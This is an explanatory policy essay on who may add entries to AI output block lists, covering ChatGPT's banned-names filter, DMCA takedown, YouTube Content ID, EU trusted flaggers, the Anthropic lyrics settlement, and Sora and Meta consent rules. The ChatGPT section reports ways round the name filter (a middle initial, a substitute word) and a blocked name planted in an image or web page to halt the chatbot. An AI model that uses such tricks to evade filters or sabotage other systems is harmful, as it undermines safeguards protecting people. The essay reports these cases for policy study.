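# Who gets to add entries to a deployed model's list of forbidden outputs

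## How outsiders come to add entries to a model's block list

A block list is the set of outputs that a developer, the company running a deployed AI model, stops the model from producing. It may include a person's name, a film character, song lyrics, or a false accusation that the model has produced before. Each entry on the list has a scope (what exactly the developer blocks) and some evidence behind it. Developers come up with many entries themselves. Others begin with a registrant, an outside person or organization that asks the developer to keep something out of the model's answers. Much of the available experience with such requests comes from websites, which have handled similar ones since the 1990s, mostly about copyright.

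### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, noticed that it could not produce the name "David Mayer". Within days they had found five more such names: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University; Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies internet governance; Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection regulator; and David Faber, who Turley believes is the CNBC anchor. ChatGPT would start answering normally, then stop. The Wall Street Journal reported in *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) that the text already on the screen vanished and an error message replaced it: "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media found in *Not Just 'David Mayer'* that typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. Spelling "David Mayer" backwards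 and asking ChatGPT to reverse it did not help.

*Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Ars Technica, 2024) reported that the names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, so the block was a separate check on the text in the ChatGPT product rather than part of the model. Zittrain reached the same view in an essay for The Atlantic, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reprinted in *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). ChatGPT worked normally if it included his middle initial, or if the user told it to write "banana" instead of his name.

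Hood's case is the best documented. ChatGPT had output a false claim that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI a 28-day deadline. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI settled the matter in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements. The technology blog Techdirt recalled in *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* that one of its readers noticed ChatGPT broke on Hood's name about a month after the threat. Scorza had publicly described how to ask OpenAI to erase his data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. His request is on record, and it is easy to infer, though still an inference, that it caused the block.

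OpenAI has explained only one of the five entries, Zittrain's, which he had not requested. The company told him that it had spot-checked the names of a few professors around 2023, and he concludes that the checker saw fabrications about him and added his name. OpenAI also told him that the blocking mechanism was a patch from early 2023 and that the list held a "tiny number" of names, added because of privacy requests or persistent hallucinations (false statements that a model produces as fluently as true ones).

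Explanations for the Turley and Faber entries are only guesses. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Turley sexually harassed someone on a student trip to Alaska, citing a Washington Post article. Neither the trip nor the article existed. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that he did not sue, that OpenAI never contacted him, and that the errors lasted for more than a year. His case fits OpenAI's general explanation about hallucinations, but the company has not confirmed that it applies to him. Nobody has given a confirmed reason for Faber's entry, though Techdirt suggests another privacy request.

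Reporters ruled out some theories. The New York Times cites work by both professors in its copyright suit against OpenAI, but 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited there and got no errors. A defamation suit didn't automatically put a name on the list either, since the model could still output the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI in 2023. Techdirt accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge. The Ars reporter, Benj Edwards, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the Hood settlement and existed to prevent false statements about people. OpenAI later gave Zittrain an account that supports Edwards on the date and on much of the purpose, but it doesn't settle the individual cases, apart from Zittrain's own.

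The cartoonist Ted Rall's name may also have been blocked. He reports that ChatGPT would not produce it after he accused the chatbot of libel in a 2023 newspaper column. His evidence is a colleague's conversation with ChatGPT about him, which continued without his name. The six known names ended the chat, so if Rall is right, a different mechanism may have blocked his.

#### Namesakes and booby-trapped pages

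David Mayer's name was on the list because one of OpenAI's tools had flagged it by mistake, according to the company. OpenAI never identified which David Mayer, if any, the entry referred to. Online speculation centred on David Mayer de Rothschild, who denied having made any request. Another candidate was a theatre historian who had already died. Security agencies had once confused him with a Chechen militant who used the same name as an alias.

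The filter could not have told these men apart, because it only compared strings of letters. The block applied to everyone called David Mayer, so a teacher with a David Mayer in class, to use Ars Technica's example, could not have had ChatGPT sort the class list. Even a justified entry, such as Brian Hood's, would also block other people with the same name. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs some way of making shared names unique. But adding a middle initial to a blocked name lets it through the filter, even when it refers to the person the block was meant for.

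Outsiders could also use a name already on the list to stop the model from responding. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type into a picture of a mathematical equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user would not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could do the same with text. ChatGPT can search the web and read pages, so a forbidden name anywhere on a page would probably stop it from handling that page. Goodside demonstrated the trick with an image, while the web-page version is an extrapolation from how the filter behaved.

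#### What became of the blocks

By December 3, 2024, OpenAI had lifted the block on David Mayer but not on the other five names, as The Independent noted in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. Two weeks later the company told Zittrain that the 2023 patch was still running largely unmodified and that something more refined was on its to-do list. In April 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked ChatGPT "Who is Jonathan Turley?" several times and got the old error message each time. The group took this as political censorship, but that is hard to reconcile with the other names on the list, and Turley did not believe that OpenAI was retaliating against him. It is unclear whether his name still triggers an error in December 2026. OpenAI would discuss only Zittrain's own case with him, so outsiders have had to test other names themselves.

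Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, with or without an account, can now formally request that ChatGPT stop giving certain personal information about them. Applicants send links to the chats in question, detailed reasons and proof of identity. OpenAI weighs privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, and may refuse. This is a simple registry, an organised system through which registrants submit entries, run by one developer. The remedy is narrower than a ban on a name, but OpenAI does not explain in that document how it enforces the requests it grants.

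### Output filters, and takedown before AI

The software that cut ChatGPT off is an output filter. It checks a model's output, finished or in progress, before the user sees it or very shortly afterwards. According to *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a provider can run this check with another language model or by comparing the output with a store of unwanted responses. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) distinguishes crude filters, which look for the exact full name of someone who has asked for erasure, from subtler ones that also catch other ways of referring to that person. ChatGPT's name filter was evidently close to the crude kind.

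Developers resort to such filters partly because they cannot reliably correct the model. The Decoder reported on a GDPR complaint in which OpenAI said it could not correct the data about the complainant. OpenAI could block prompts containing the person's name, but this was too cumbersome to be a lasting solution.

Websites that store other people's files have an older and better-defined procedure. Under notice and takedown, a host removes a specific item after receiving a complaint about it. The model for most such systems is section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. It protects a host from damages over material that its users have stored, on several conditions, one of which is that the host acts on valid notices. The steps run as follows:

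1. The copyright owner, or an agent, sends the host a signed notice. It identifies the work, identifies the allegedly infringing material and gives enough information to locate it. The sender states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and swears, under penalty of perjury, to having authority to act for the owner.
2. The host removes the material or disables access to it "expeditiously", and promptly takes reasonable steps to tell the user who posted it.
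3. That user may send a counter-notice, a formal reply asking for restoration. It includes a statement under penalty of perjury that the user believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake, and it accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court.
4. The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant, and restores the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving it, unless the complainant first notifies the host of a lawsuit to restrain the user.

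No court has to review the dispute unless the complainant sues. The host does not have to judge who is right, and it has no general duty to search for other copies.

Some platforms go further and use software to match content. The software computes a hash, a short code derived from a file, and compares it with the codes of listed works. A perceptual hash can also match near copies. YouTube's Content ID applies a form of matching to new uploads, so rights holders need not complain about each one. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosts to accept notices of illegal content and give reasons for removals. It also requires online platforms to give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, bodies that a national authority has accredited.

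### One file, or every future answer

A DMCA notice identifies a file that somebody put at a specific address. Anyone handling the complaint can open the file to check it, and the complaint is resolved once the host deletes it.

A person complaining about a model has no separate stored item to point to. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, trace the path from creative works, through datasets and training, to a deployed service that generates new works from statistical patterns in the training data in response to users' prompts. A curator can remove an improperly licensed work from a training dataset, but removing it from a model already trained on that dataset is much harder. Lee and colleagues consider it difficult even to determine how much of a work a model contains.

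A complaint has to cover outputs that do not exist yet. The false story about Hood, for example, could reappear as a sentence in a biography, as a line in a table of convicted officials, or in French. These versions might have no phrase in common, and deleting the chat in which he first saw the story would not prevent any of them. He needed notice and blocking, a procedure in which a developer receives a complaint about something a model has produced and stops the model from producing it in future.

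A takedown applies to the file at a given address, but blocking a model's output requires somebody to describe what to block. A narrow description lets paraphrases through, while a broad one also blocks things nobody objected to. OpenAI in effect chose a very broad description, the name "Brian Hood". Hood had complained about the false claim that he was a criminal, but the block also removed the true account that he had exposed the crime.

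Bad block-list entries are also harder to contest than bad DMCA notices. The DMCA relies on the person who posted the file to contest a notice, and that person knows what was removed and has a reason to want it back. An answer suppressed by a filter has no poster to do this. The filter harms users who see an error message, people who share a blocked name and may never find out, and sometimes the person it was supposed to help. Turley asks whether there should be a "right to be known" alongside the right to be forgotten, and notes that US law has no established precedent for one.

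A block also applies to every new answer until someone withdraws it, which may be long after the reason for it has expired.

The contrast is less sharp for copied material. Content matching already applies to future uploads, and Lee and colleagues note that some outputs are memorised duplicates of training examples. A hash or text comparison could catch many of those. It is much less useful against a film character in a new pose or an accusation in new words, because there is no fixed original to compare.

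### The decisions a list operator must take

Whoever runs a block list, whether one developer or several sharing a registry, has to settle these matters, roughly in this order:

1. Who may add an entry. The candidates include the person concerned, a rights holder, an accredited body and the developer's own staff.
2. What happens to people and works that nobody has listed. Most people will never test a chatbot for false statements about themselves.
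3. What an entry must state and prove. OpenAI tells applicants that it cannot independently investigate disputed facts, so the evidence they send carries most of the weight.
4. How to turn the entry into a working block, by matching exact words or by some means of recognising meaning.
5. How much overblocking to accept, that is, how much lawful output a valid entry may take with it, and how to measure it.
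6. How to find and deter false entries, where the claim behind the entry is mistaken or dishonest.
7. Whom to tell about a block, and who may appeal against it.
8. What to publish. Zittrain wants an independent record of how developers shape their models' answers, but a public list of forbidden names would also be a list of words for sabotaging web pages.
9. How to treat a government's order or request, particularly one that arrives with a demand for secrecy.
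10. Whether to admit safety entries, which are meant to prevent serious harm to the public and may describe something too dangerous to circulate even among the people who maintain the list.

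## Choosing who may add entries

The operator of a block list can give outsiders more or less power over it. OpenAI's privacy form only lets people make requests. An operator could go further and promise to read some registrants' requests first, or to answer them in writing. It could also let registrants add entries before any employee reviews them. A court can order a developer to block something even if the developer objects. The case for admitting any group depends on which of these powers its members would get, because mistaken requests do little harm, but an entry added by mistake may affect every user of the model.

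### The developer alone

Under the simplest rule, outsiders may complain but only the developer's staff can add entries. The developer can test whether its model produces the output and what else a block would stop. It may also be sued if the model defames someone or reproduces a song. This rule prevents dishonest outsiders from registering entries and lets the developer keep the list short, as OpenAI did.

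OpenAI's history is the best evidence against letting only the developer add entries, since the David Mayer and Zittrain entries both came from inside the company. This rule also relies on the developer to notice problems, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to check what its model produced about Hood, an Australian mayor, until he complained.

### Anyone with a web form

An open form suits people in Hood's position. He had one complaint and no industry body behind him, but he knew better than anyone at OpenAI whether he had been to prison. A rule requiring a track record or accreditation would have excluded him and most other people a model might defame. Under US copyright law, too, any copyright owner may send a DMCA notice, however few works they own.

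YouTube runs a public copyright form alongside more restricted tools, and its figures illustrate the drawbacks of open access. In 2025, 295,531 rights holders used the form, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which draws on YouTube's latest transparency report. Uploaders filed just over 267,000 counter-notices, contesting 9.9% of the form's removals, which implies about 2.7 million removals, or roughly nine per claimant. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the requests to be likely false claims of ownership.

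Most requests pass review, though. In the second half of 2023, YouTube removed 86.3% of the videos people reported through the form. It rejected 6.17% of requests as abuse and 6.48% as invalid. Invalid requests include honest mistakes, such as using a copyright form for a trademark complaint. The abusers included creators attacking rivals' videos and companies trying to stifle criticism.

Smaller operators have the same trouble. In its *Transparency Report Update* (2026), Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reported that bad actors continued to exploit the DMCA process in the second half of 2025 and increasingly use AI to do it. If AI means a plausible notice takes almost no effort to write, the operator of an open form will have to spend more on checking, since the form charges registrants nothing.

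### Vetted rights holders

YouTube gives stronger tools to fewer people. Anyone whose removal request succeeds gets access to the Copyright Match Tool, which looks for further copies of the removed video and shows them to the claimant. The claimant then decides what to do about each copy. Channels in the YouTube Partner Program, which lets creators earn advertising money, get the tool automatically for their own uploads.

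Content ID goes much further by letting each partner supply reference files of its works and decide in advance whether a match should block the video, send its advertising revenue to the partner or only track its views. The matching system then makes most claims without anyone watching the video.

To get access, an applicant must show a need for a large-scale tool, an understanding of copyright and the resources to run the system. YouTube explained in its report for the second half of 2022 that the main evidence is a history of complete and valid removal requests. Rejected applicants can appeal by replying to the decision email or reapply after 90 days. Smaller creators who don't qualify can work through a service provider that already has access.

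The table below shows the number of users of each tool in 2025 and YouTube's most detailed figures on bad requests, which cover July to December 2023. The Enterprise Webform is a version of the public form for experienced, high-volume claimants.

| Tool | Who may use it | Rights holders using it, 2025 | Likely false ownership claims, late 2023 | Other invalid requests, late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
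| Public web form | Any logged-in user | 295,531 | 6.17% | 6.48% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Partner Program channels, and anyone with a successful removal request | 173,338 | 0.96% | 4.04% |
| Enterprise Webform | Content ID partners and a small number of other approved senders | No figure | 0.00% | 1.34% |
| Content ID | Vetted companies and service providers | 4,454 of the 7,626 with access | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

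The 4,454 active Content ID partners accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube in 2025. They made just over 2.5 billion claims, an average of about 560,000 each. YouTube deliberately keeps the group small. The number of partners with access fell from more than 9,000 at the end of 2022 to 7,626 in 2025, and TorrentFreak quotes YouTube as saying that it regularly evaluates partners and sometimes removes them.

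YouTube defends the restriction by pointing out that a bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, while a bad request through the web form affects one or a handful. In one case a news channel uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as a reference. Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own.

YouTube also stresses that attempted abuse is more than ten times as common through the web form as through its other removal tools. That is good evidence for vetting people who send removal requests, but much weaker evidence about Content ID, because YouTube counts Content ID claims separately and publishes no abuse rate for them. In 2025, uploaders disputed 12.8 million Content ID claims and won about two-thirds of the disputes. Those roughly 8.7 million failed claims were about three times the total number of removals made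 through the web form. Most of them may have been honest, but an automated system run by a few thousand reputable companies can still make more mistakes in total than a form open to everybody.

Being a large, well-known company doesn't make a registrant careful either. Aylo, the parent company of Pornhub, sent Google more copyright complaints about search results than anyone else in November 2026. Van der Sar found in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* that most of the addresses Aylo reported were not in Google's search index. Those complaints weren't necessarily false, since Aylo may well have owned the material, but Google had nothing to remove.

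An entry on a model's block list is more like a Content ID reference file than a web-form request, because it applies to every future answer. For over 90% of their claims in 2025, Content ID partners chose to take the video's revenue and leave it online. A block list is harsher because it has no such option, so a bad entry always deprives users of an answer. By YouTube's reasoning, strangers should not be able to write entries directly, but letting them submit entries for human review through an open form would be much less risky.

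YouTube's admission test would work badly for personal complaints because it requires applicants to have many works and a team to manage them. A film studio worried about hundreds of characters could pass, but a private person trying to stop one false accusation would fail, however good the evidence.

### Accredited bodies

The EU's trusted flagger scheme takes the choice of registrants away from the platforms, which used to pick their own partners for this work, as Tech Policy Press' *Building Trust in the Digital Service Act's Trusted Flaggers* explains. Article 22 of the DSA lays down the procedure:

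1. An organisation based in the EU applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, in the country where it is established. In Ireland, for instance, this is the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán.
2. It must show expertise in finding and reporting illegal content, independence from online platforms, and diligent, accurate and objective working methods.
3. The coordinator grants the status for particular areas of expertise. It is valid throughout the EU.
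4. Platforms must give priority to the flagger's notices in those areas and decide on them without undue delay.
5. At least once a year, the flagger publishes a report on the notices it has sent and what the platforms did about them.

Accreditation only gives a flagger's notices priority. Platforms keep "sole responsibility" for deciding whether to remove anything, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. They can report a flagger to the coordinator if it sends a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices. The coordinator may then investigate, suspending the flagger in the meantime, and can revoke its accreditation.

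Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* that national coordinators had accredited 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states by November 6, 2026. The Commission had counted just over 70 in late May. The flaggers include child-protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations and commercial anti-piracy firms. The Central Bank of Ireland holds the status for scams and fraud, the German group HateAid for illegal speech and online abuse, and the French branch of an animal charity for animal welfare. About a third of the bodies on the Commission's list in spring 2026 listed intellectual property as one of their areas.

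Supporters see accreditation as a way to get accurate notices without letting companies choose their own critics. It can also help people who would struggle alone, such as victims of online abuse, who can take the problem to a specialist group that knows the law and can contact the platform directly. The Commission expects such notices to be more accurate than an average user's, but this expectation isn't backed by measured error rates like YouTube's.

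The weak points are consistency and independence. Each country runs its own accreditation, so the Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on how coordinators should award, suspend and revoke the status. It planned to adopt a final version in the second half of the year, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026). Accreditation requires independence from platforms but not from governments. That gap became controversial in October, when the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek the status. Twenty-eight human rights groups oppose the plan, according to Gullo's *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat* (2026).

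#### Whether the scheme covers chatbots

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. By January 2027, OpenAI must meet extra obligations, including assessing and reducing the risk that its service spreads illegal content. The announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web in response to prompts.

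The category matters because Article 22 binds only online platforms. The Commission classed Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users spread content to the public, but it did not class ChatGPT as one. As the law is worded, then, OpenAI has no duty to prioritize a trusted flagger's complaint about a ChatGPT answer.

Legal scholars Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) disagree with the classification. In *Between search and platform*, they argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform, and that both are kinds of hosting service. If a court or the Commission accepted that ChatGPT is partly a platform, Article 22 could apply to at least that part.

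It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the existing designation covers, since many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, in *The EU's move*, treats it as an open question whether the Commission will apply the DSA to the whole service or only to the search features.

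OpenAI could still give trusted flaggers a priority channel for ChatGPT. Article 35 of the DSA, which does apply to very large search engines, lists cooperation with trusted flaggers among the measures a company can take to reduce risk, so OpenAI could include the channel in its compliance plan. It could also offer one voluntarily, as the DSA permits any company to do. The August decision covered no other chatbot.

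### Parties to an agreement

In the United States, some registrants have obtained access by suing. In October 2023, music publishers including Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic, alleging that its Claude models infringed their copyright in song lyrics. The complaint listed 500 songs and claimed rights in millions. The publishers also requested a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is under way. They asked, among other things, that Anthropic keep the guardrails it uses to stop Claude from producing copyrighted text.

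The two sides settled that part of the dispute at the end of 2024, and the judge approved their agreement on January 2, 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to keep the existing guardrails and apply them consistently to new models and products. The company may change them as long as the change does not "materially diminish" how well they work.

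While the case lasts, the publishers may notify Anthropic in writing that the guardrails are failing to stop output that reproduces, distributes or displays their lyrics, in whole or in part, or that creates derivative works from their songs. Anthropic must then:

- respond "expeditiously" and investigate, with the publishers cooperating in good faith;
- send a detailed written answer stating when and how it will deal with the problem, or state clearly that it does not intend to;
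- accept the court's authority to enforce the agreement. The publishers can ask the judge to step in quickly if they are dissatisfied.

This gives the publishers less than a Content ID partner has, since they can't add an entry themselves and Anthropic may refuse. But any refusal must be explicit, and the judge already knows the case, whereas someone whose request through OpenAI's form fails has to start from nothing with a regulator or a court. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute* reported that Universal called the agreement "a positive step forward" but stressed that the fight over training continued. The agreement also suited Anthropic, which admitted no liability and kept control over the design of its filters.

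People outside the case cannot use the procedure, including songwriters whose publishers were not plaintiffs and users who think Claude refuses too much. The terms protect the guardrails from becoming weaker but do not limit how much lawful output they may block. Before loosening a filter that blocked quotation in music criticism, for example, Anthropic would have to consider whether the publishers would call the change a material reduction. The agreement also sets no deadline in days and does not require Anthropic to publish the notices it receives.

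Guardrails also carry a legal risk for the developer. In October 2025 the court found the publishers' claim for contributory infringement, meaning liability for helping others to infringe, detailed enough to proceed, but did not rule on its merits. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a law firm's summary, attributes this decision partly to the publishers' allegations about the guardrails. A developer's lawyers might still worry that a registry full of complaints would be evidence of what the company knew.

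### Courts only

Many civil-liberties groups would allow only a judge to make a block compulsory. The best-known statement of this view is the Manila Principles on Intermediary Liability, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and other civil-society groups launched in 2015. Under the principles, the law should not require an intermediary (a company that carries other people's content) to restrict anything until an independent and impartial court has found it unlawful. The court's order should identify the material, give the legal basis and, where appropriate, state how long the restriction will last.

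The reasoning is that a company that could be liable for keeping something up, but faces no penalty for taking it down, will give in to weak complaints. Its staff are also poorly placed to judge whether a statement is defamatory or a quotation is fair use. A court hears evidence from both sides, gives reasons and can be overruled on appeal. EFF still makes the argument about liability. It commented on the draft trusted flagger guidelines in July 2026 with the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, and *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission* (York, 2026) describes both groups as long-standing defenders of intermediaries' protection from liability.

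The Anthropic case gives this position some support. Besides guardrails, the publishers wanted an order to stop the company from training future models on their lyrics. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge refused, finding the request overbroad and unnecessary to prevent irreparable harm. A web form would have provided no comparable check on whether a registrant's request was too broad.

Courts can also be slow. In the same case, more than thirteen months passed between the publishers' first request for an injunction and the approval of the agreement on guardrails, partly because the publishers had sued in a state whose courts lacked jurisdiction over Anthropic. Large publishers can afford a case that long, but Hood might have spent more on lawyers than he could hope to recover, while ChatGPT kept repeating the false claim.

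A supporter of the Manila Principles can fairly reply that they limit only what the law may compel, so OpenAI would have been free to help Hood voluntarily. But this leaves people without money dependent on the company's goodwill. The principles also fit chatbots imperfectly, because they protect companies that carry other people's words, while a chatbot's false accusation comes from the developer's own product. Shielding the developer from liability until a judge has ruled is harder to justify when no user wrote the statement.

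Another difficulty is that if a publisher sues a developer over a filter, neither side has much reason to speak for the users who will lose lawful answers. A judge can ask about those users but may hear no evidence about them unless someone else joins the case.

### Speed, cost, abuse and accountability

An operator can use different rules for different kinds of entry. YouTube combines open and restricted access, and gives stronger tools to claimants with a record of valid requests. A developer could likewise review every request from a newcomer and let only registrants with a good record add entries directly. It could trace those registrants' mistakes and withdraw their access. The ratings for block lists in the comparison below are judgements based on the cases above, since nobody has measured these rules side by side on a deployed model.

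| Who may add entries | Speed | Cost to the registrant | Exposure to abuse | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Fast once staff notice a problem | None, but an outsider cannot insist on anything | No direct route for outsiders; internal mistakes remain | Weak, unless a regulator or court intervenes |
| Anyone with a web form | Depends on the queue for review | Little or nothing | High: over 6% of requests on YouTube looked like false ownership claims | The operator can reject requests and close accounts |
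| Vetted rights holders | Immediate, if matching is automatic | High: staff and expertise, or a service provider | Fewer dishonest requests, but one error can spread to thousands of items | The operator can withdraw access |
| Accredited bodies | Priority over ordinary complaints, with no fixed deadline | An application, proof of expertise and annual reports | Probably low, but unmeasured | Public reports; a regulator can suspend or revoke the status |
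| Parties to an agreement | "Expeditious" in Anthropic's case, after a long negotiation | A lawsuit or strong bargaining power | Low risk of impostors; little protection against overbroad demands | A court can enforce the terms, but users have no part in them |
| Courts only | Months or years | Legal fees, often very large | Lowest, though absent users may go unheard | Strongest: evidence, reasons and a right of appeal |

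## Choosing what happens to people and works that nobody has listed

Most people and works will never appear on a block list, so the operator needs a default rule for them. Under an opt-out default, the model may produce anything until somebody objects, so the list contains prohibitions. Under an opt-in default, the model may produce certain protected things, such as a living person's face or a film character, only after the person or owner has agreed. The list then contains permissions, and the model should refuse everything else in the protected category.

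The default also determines who does the work. With opt-out, an illustrator has to learn that a new product exists, find the form, describe each character and repeat this for the next developer. If she never hears about the product, her characters stay available. With opt-in, the developer has to ask her, and users can't generate her characters until she agrees. The developer also has to recognise her characters before she has described them, which is harder than checking outputs against a list. OpenAI tried both defaults in a single product in autumn 2025.

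### Sora 2

Shortly before launching Sora 2, a model that generated video with matching speech and sound from a written prompt, OpenAI began telling talent agencies and studios how to keep their property out of it. According to the animation news site Cartoon Brew, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report, Sora would include copyrighted characters and visual styles unless their owners asked for exclusion, but it would not generate real people without permission. OpenAI did not plan to accept a single request covering everything a company owned, so a studio might have to list its characters individually.

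OpenAI released the model and its app on September 30 (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Access was by invitation, but users soon filled the app with clips of characters from *South Park*, *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*, including one of SpongeBob giving a speech as a dictator and another of him cooking illegal drugs. Disney had already opted out (Jackson, *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, 2025), and users reported that they could not generate Spider-Man or Darth Vader. The opt-out worked for a company that OpenAI had reason to contact and that had lawyers ready to reply. Cartoon Brew expected that independent artists would have to discover the policy on their own.

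On Friday, October 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a blog post, which Cartoon Brew reprinted, that rights holders would get "more granular control" over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls". They could specify how Sora might use a character, or forbid its use entirely. OpenAI would also try sharing revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear. Altman warned that some videos would get through when they shouldn't.

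Altman didn't explain in this post what would happen to a character whose owner said nothing, though people often describe it as the moment OpenAI switched to opt-in. Cartoon Brew thought the new approach would move closer to opt-in. Jackson, writing three days later, found many characters still available and described a scheme that would eventually pay rights holders "who don't opt out". An illustrator who has never heard of Sora would have their characters blocked by default under an opt-in system, but not under an opt-out one.

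The criticism continued. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, complained that infringing videos "have proliferated on OpenAI's service and across social media". United Talent Agency called unlicensed use "exploitation, not innovation", and Creative Artists Agency issued a similar warning. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, said rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material.

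Later in October, OpenAI announced a firmer policy, described in MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*. All artists, performers and other individuals would have the right to decide whether and how Sora could simulate them. The company would also block well-known characters on its public feed and remove existing videos that broke the rules. The union and the agencies thanked OpenAI for listening, and together they backed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas of people.

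The union said that Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, had alerted it to possible abuses. Living people were supposed to be under opt-in from the first day, but a strict default does not protect people if the filter fails to enforce it. The dead had even less protection. In practice they were under an opt-out rule, which helped only those who had someone to object for them. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. rewriting his "I Have a Dream" speech and of Robin Williams talking on a park bench. OpenAI agreed to take down the King videos after his estate complained. Williams's daughter Zelda had to beg fans to stop sending her videos of her father.

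### What became of Sora and its controls

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close Sora. The company wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the app was losing popularity. Neither explanation involved copyright or likenesses. The app and website shut down on April 26, and OpenAI scheduled the API to shut down on September 24.

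By then Disney had changed its position. In late 2025 it agreed to license characters to OpenAI and invest up to $1 billion, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The partnership ended when the product did. The deal is some evidence for Altman's view that owners will say yes if they can set the terms, although few owners can negotiate terms like Disney's.

Altman had planned to test controls in Sora and then apply them across OpenAI's products, but it is unclear how far that went. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* covers exports, refunds and the deletion of users' data, but does not mention the choices that rights holders had registered. A rights holder who opted out of Sora in 2025 therefore can't assume that the choice applies to another OpenAI model.

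Sora may return as a tool for professional film-makers. The Information reported the plan in October 2026 in *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. According to a summary by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese site DoNews, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a start-up would sell the tool, and its founders are the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former Dropbox finance chief. OpenAI and the start-up had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights.

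### Meta's Muse Image

Meta ran into the same objection in July 2026. Its new image generator, Muse Image, let people make pictures based on any public Instagram account by mentioning the account in a prompt. Scripps News' *Meta AI image tool can use public Instagram posts* (2026) reported that Meta had automatically opted in everyone with a public profile, so anyone who objected had to opt out.

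On July 8, CAA told TheWrap that nobody should use a person's name, likeness, voice or creative work "without clear, documented consent". The agency had already raised its clients' concerns about Meta's generator, according to *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* (Ray, 2026). *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAG-AFTRA and individual actors also objected, and that Meta gave in within three days of the launch.

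*Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta kept the image generator and switched off only the ability to mention a public account. *Meta muzzles Muse* (AdNews, 2026) quotes Meta's statement, which said the company had meant to give people control over whether others could use their public content, but conceded that the feature had "missed the mark". The statement did not promise the general rule of consent that CAA had asked for, which would also cover creative work.

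Meta could have kept the feature and made it opt-in. It can normally contact the holder of an Instagram account, so it could have asked each one and left the feature off until they accepted. A developer can rarely find the owner of a cartoon character as easily. By removing the feature for everyone, Meta also took it away from people who might have enjoyed being in their friends' pictures.

### The Human Consent Registry

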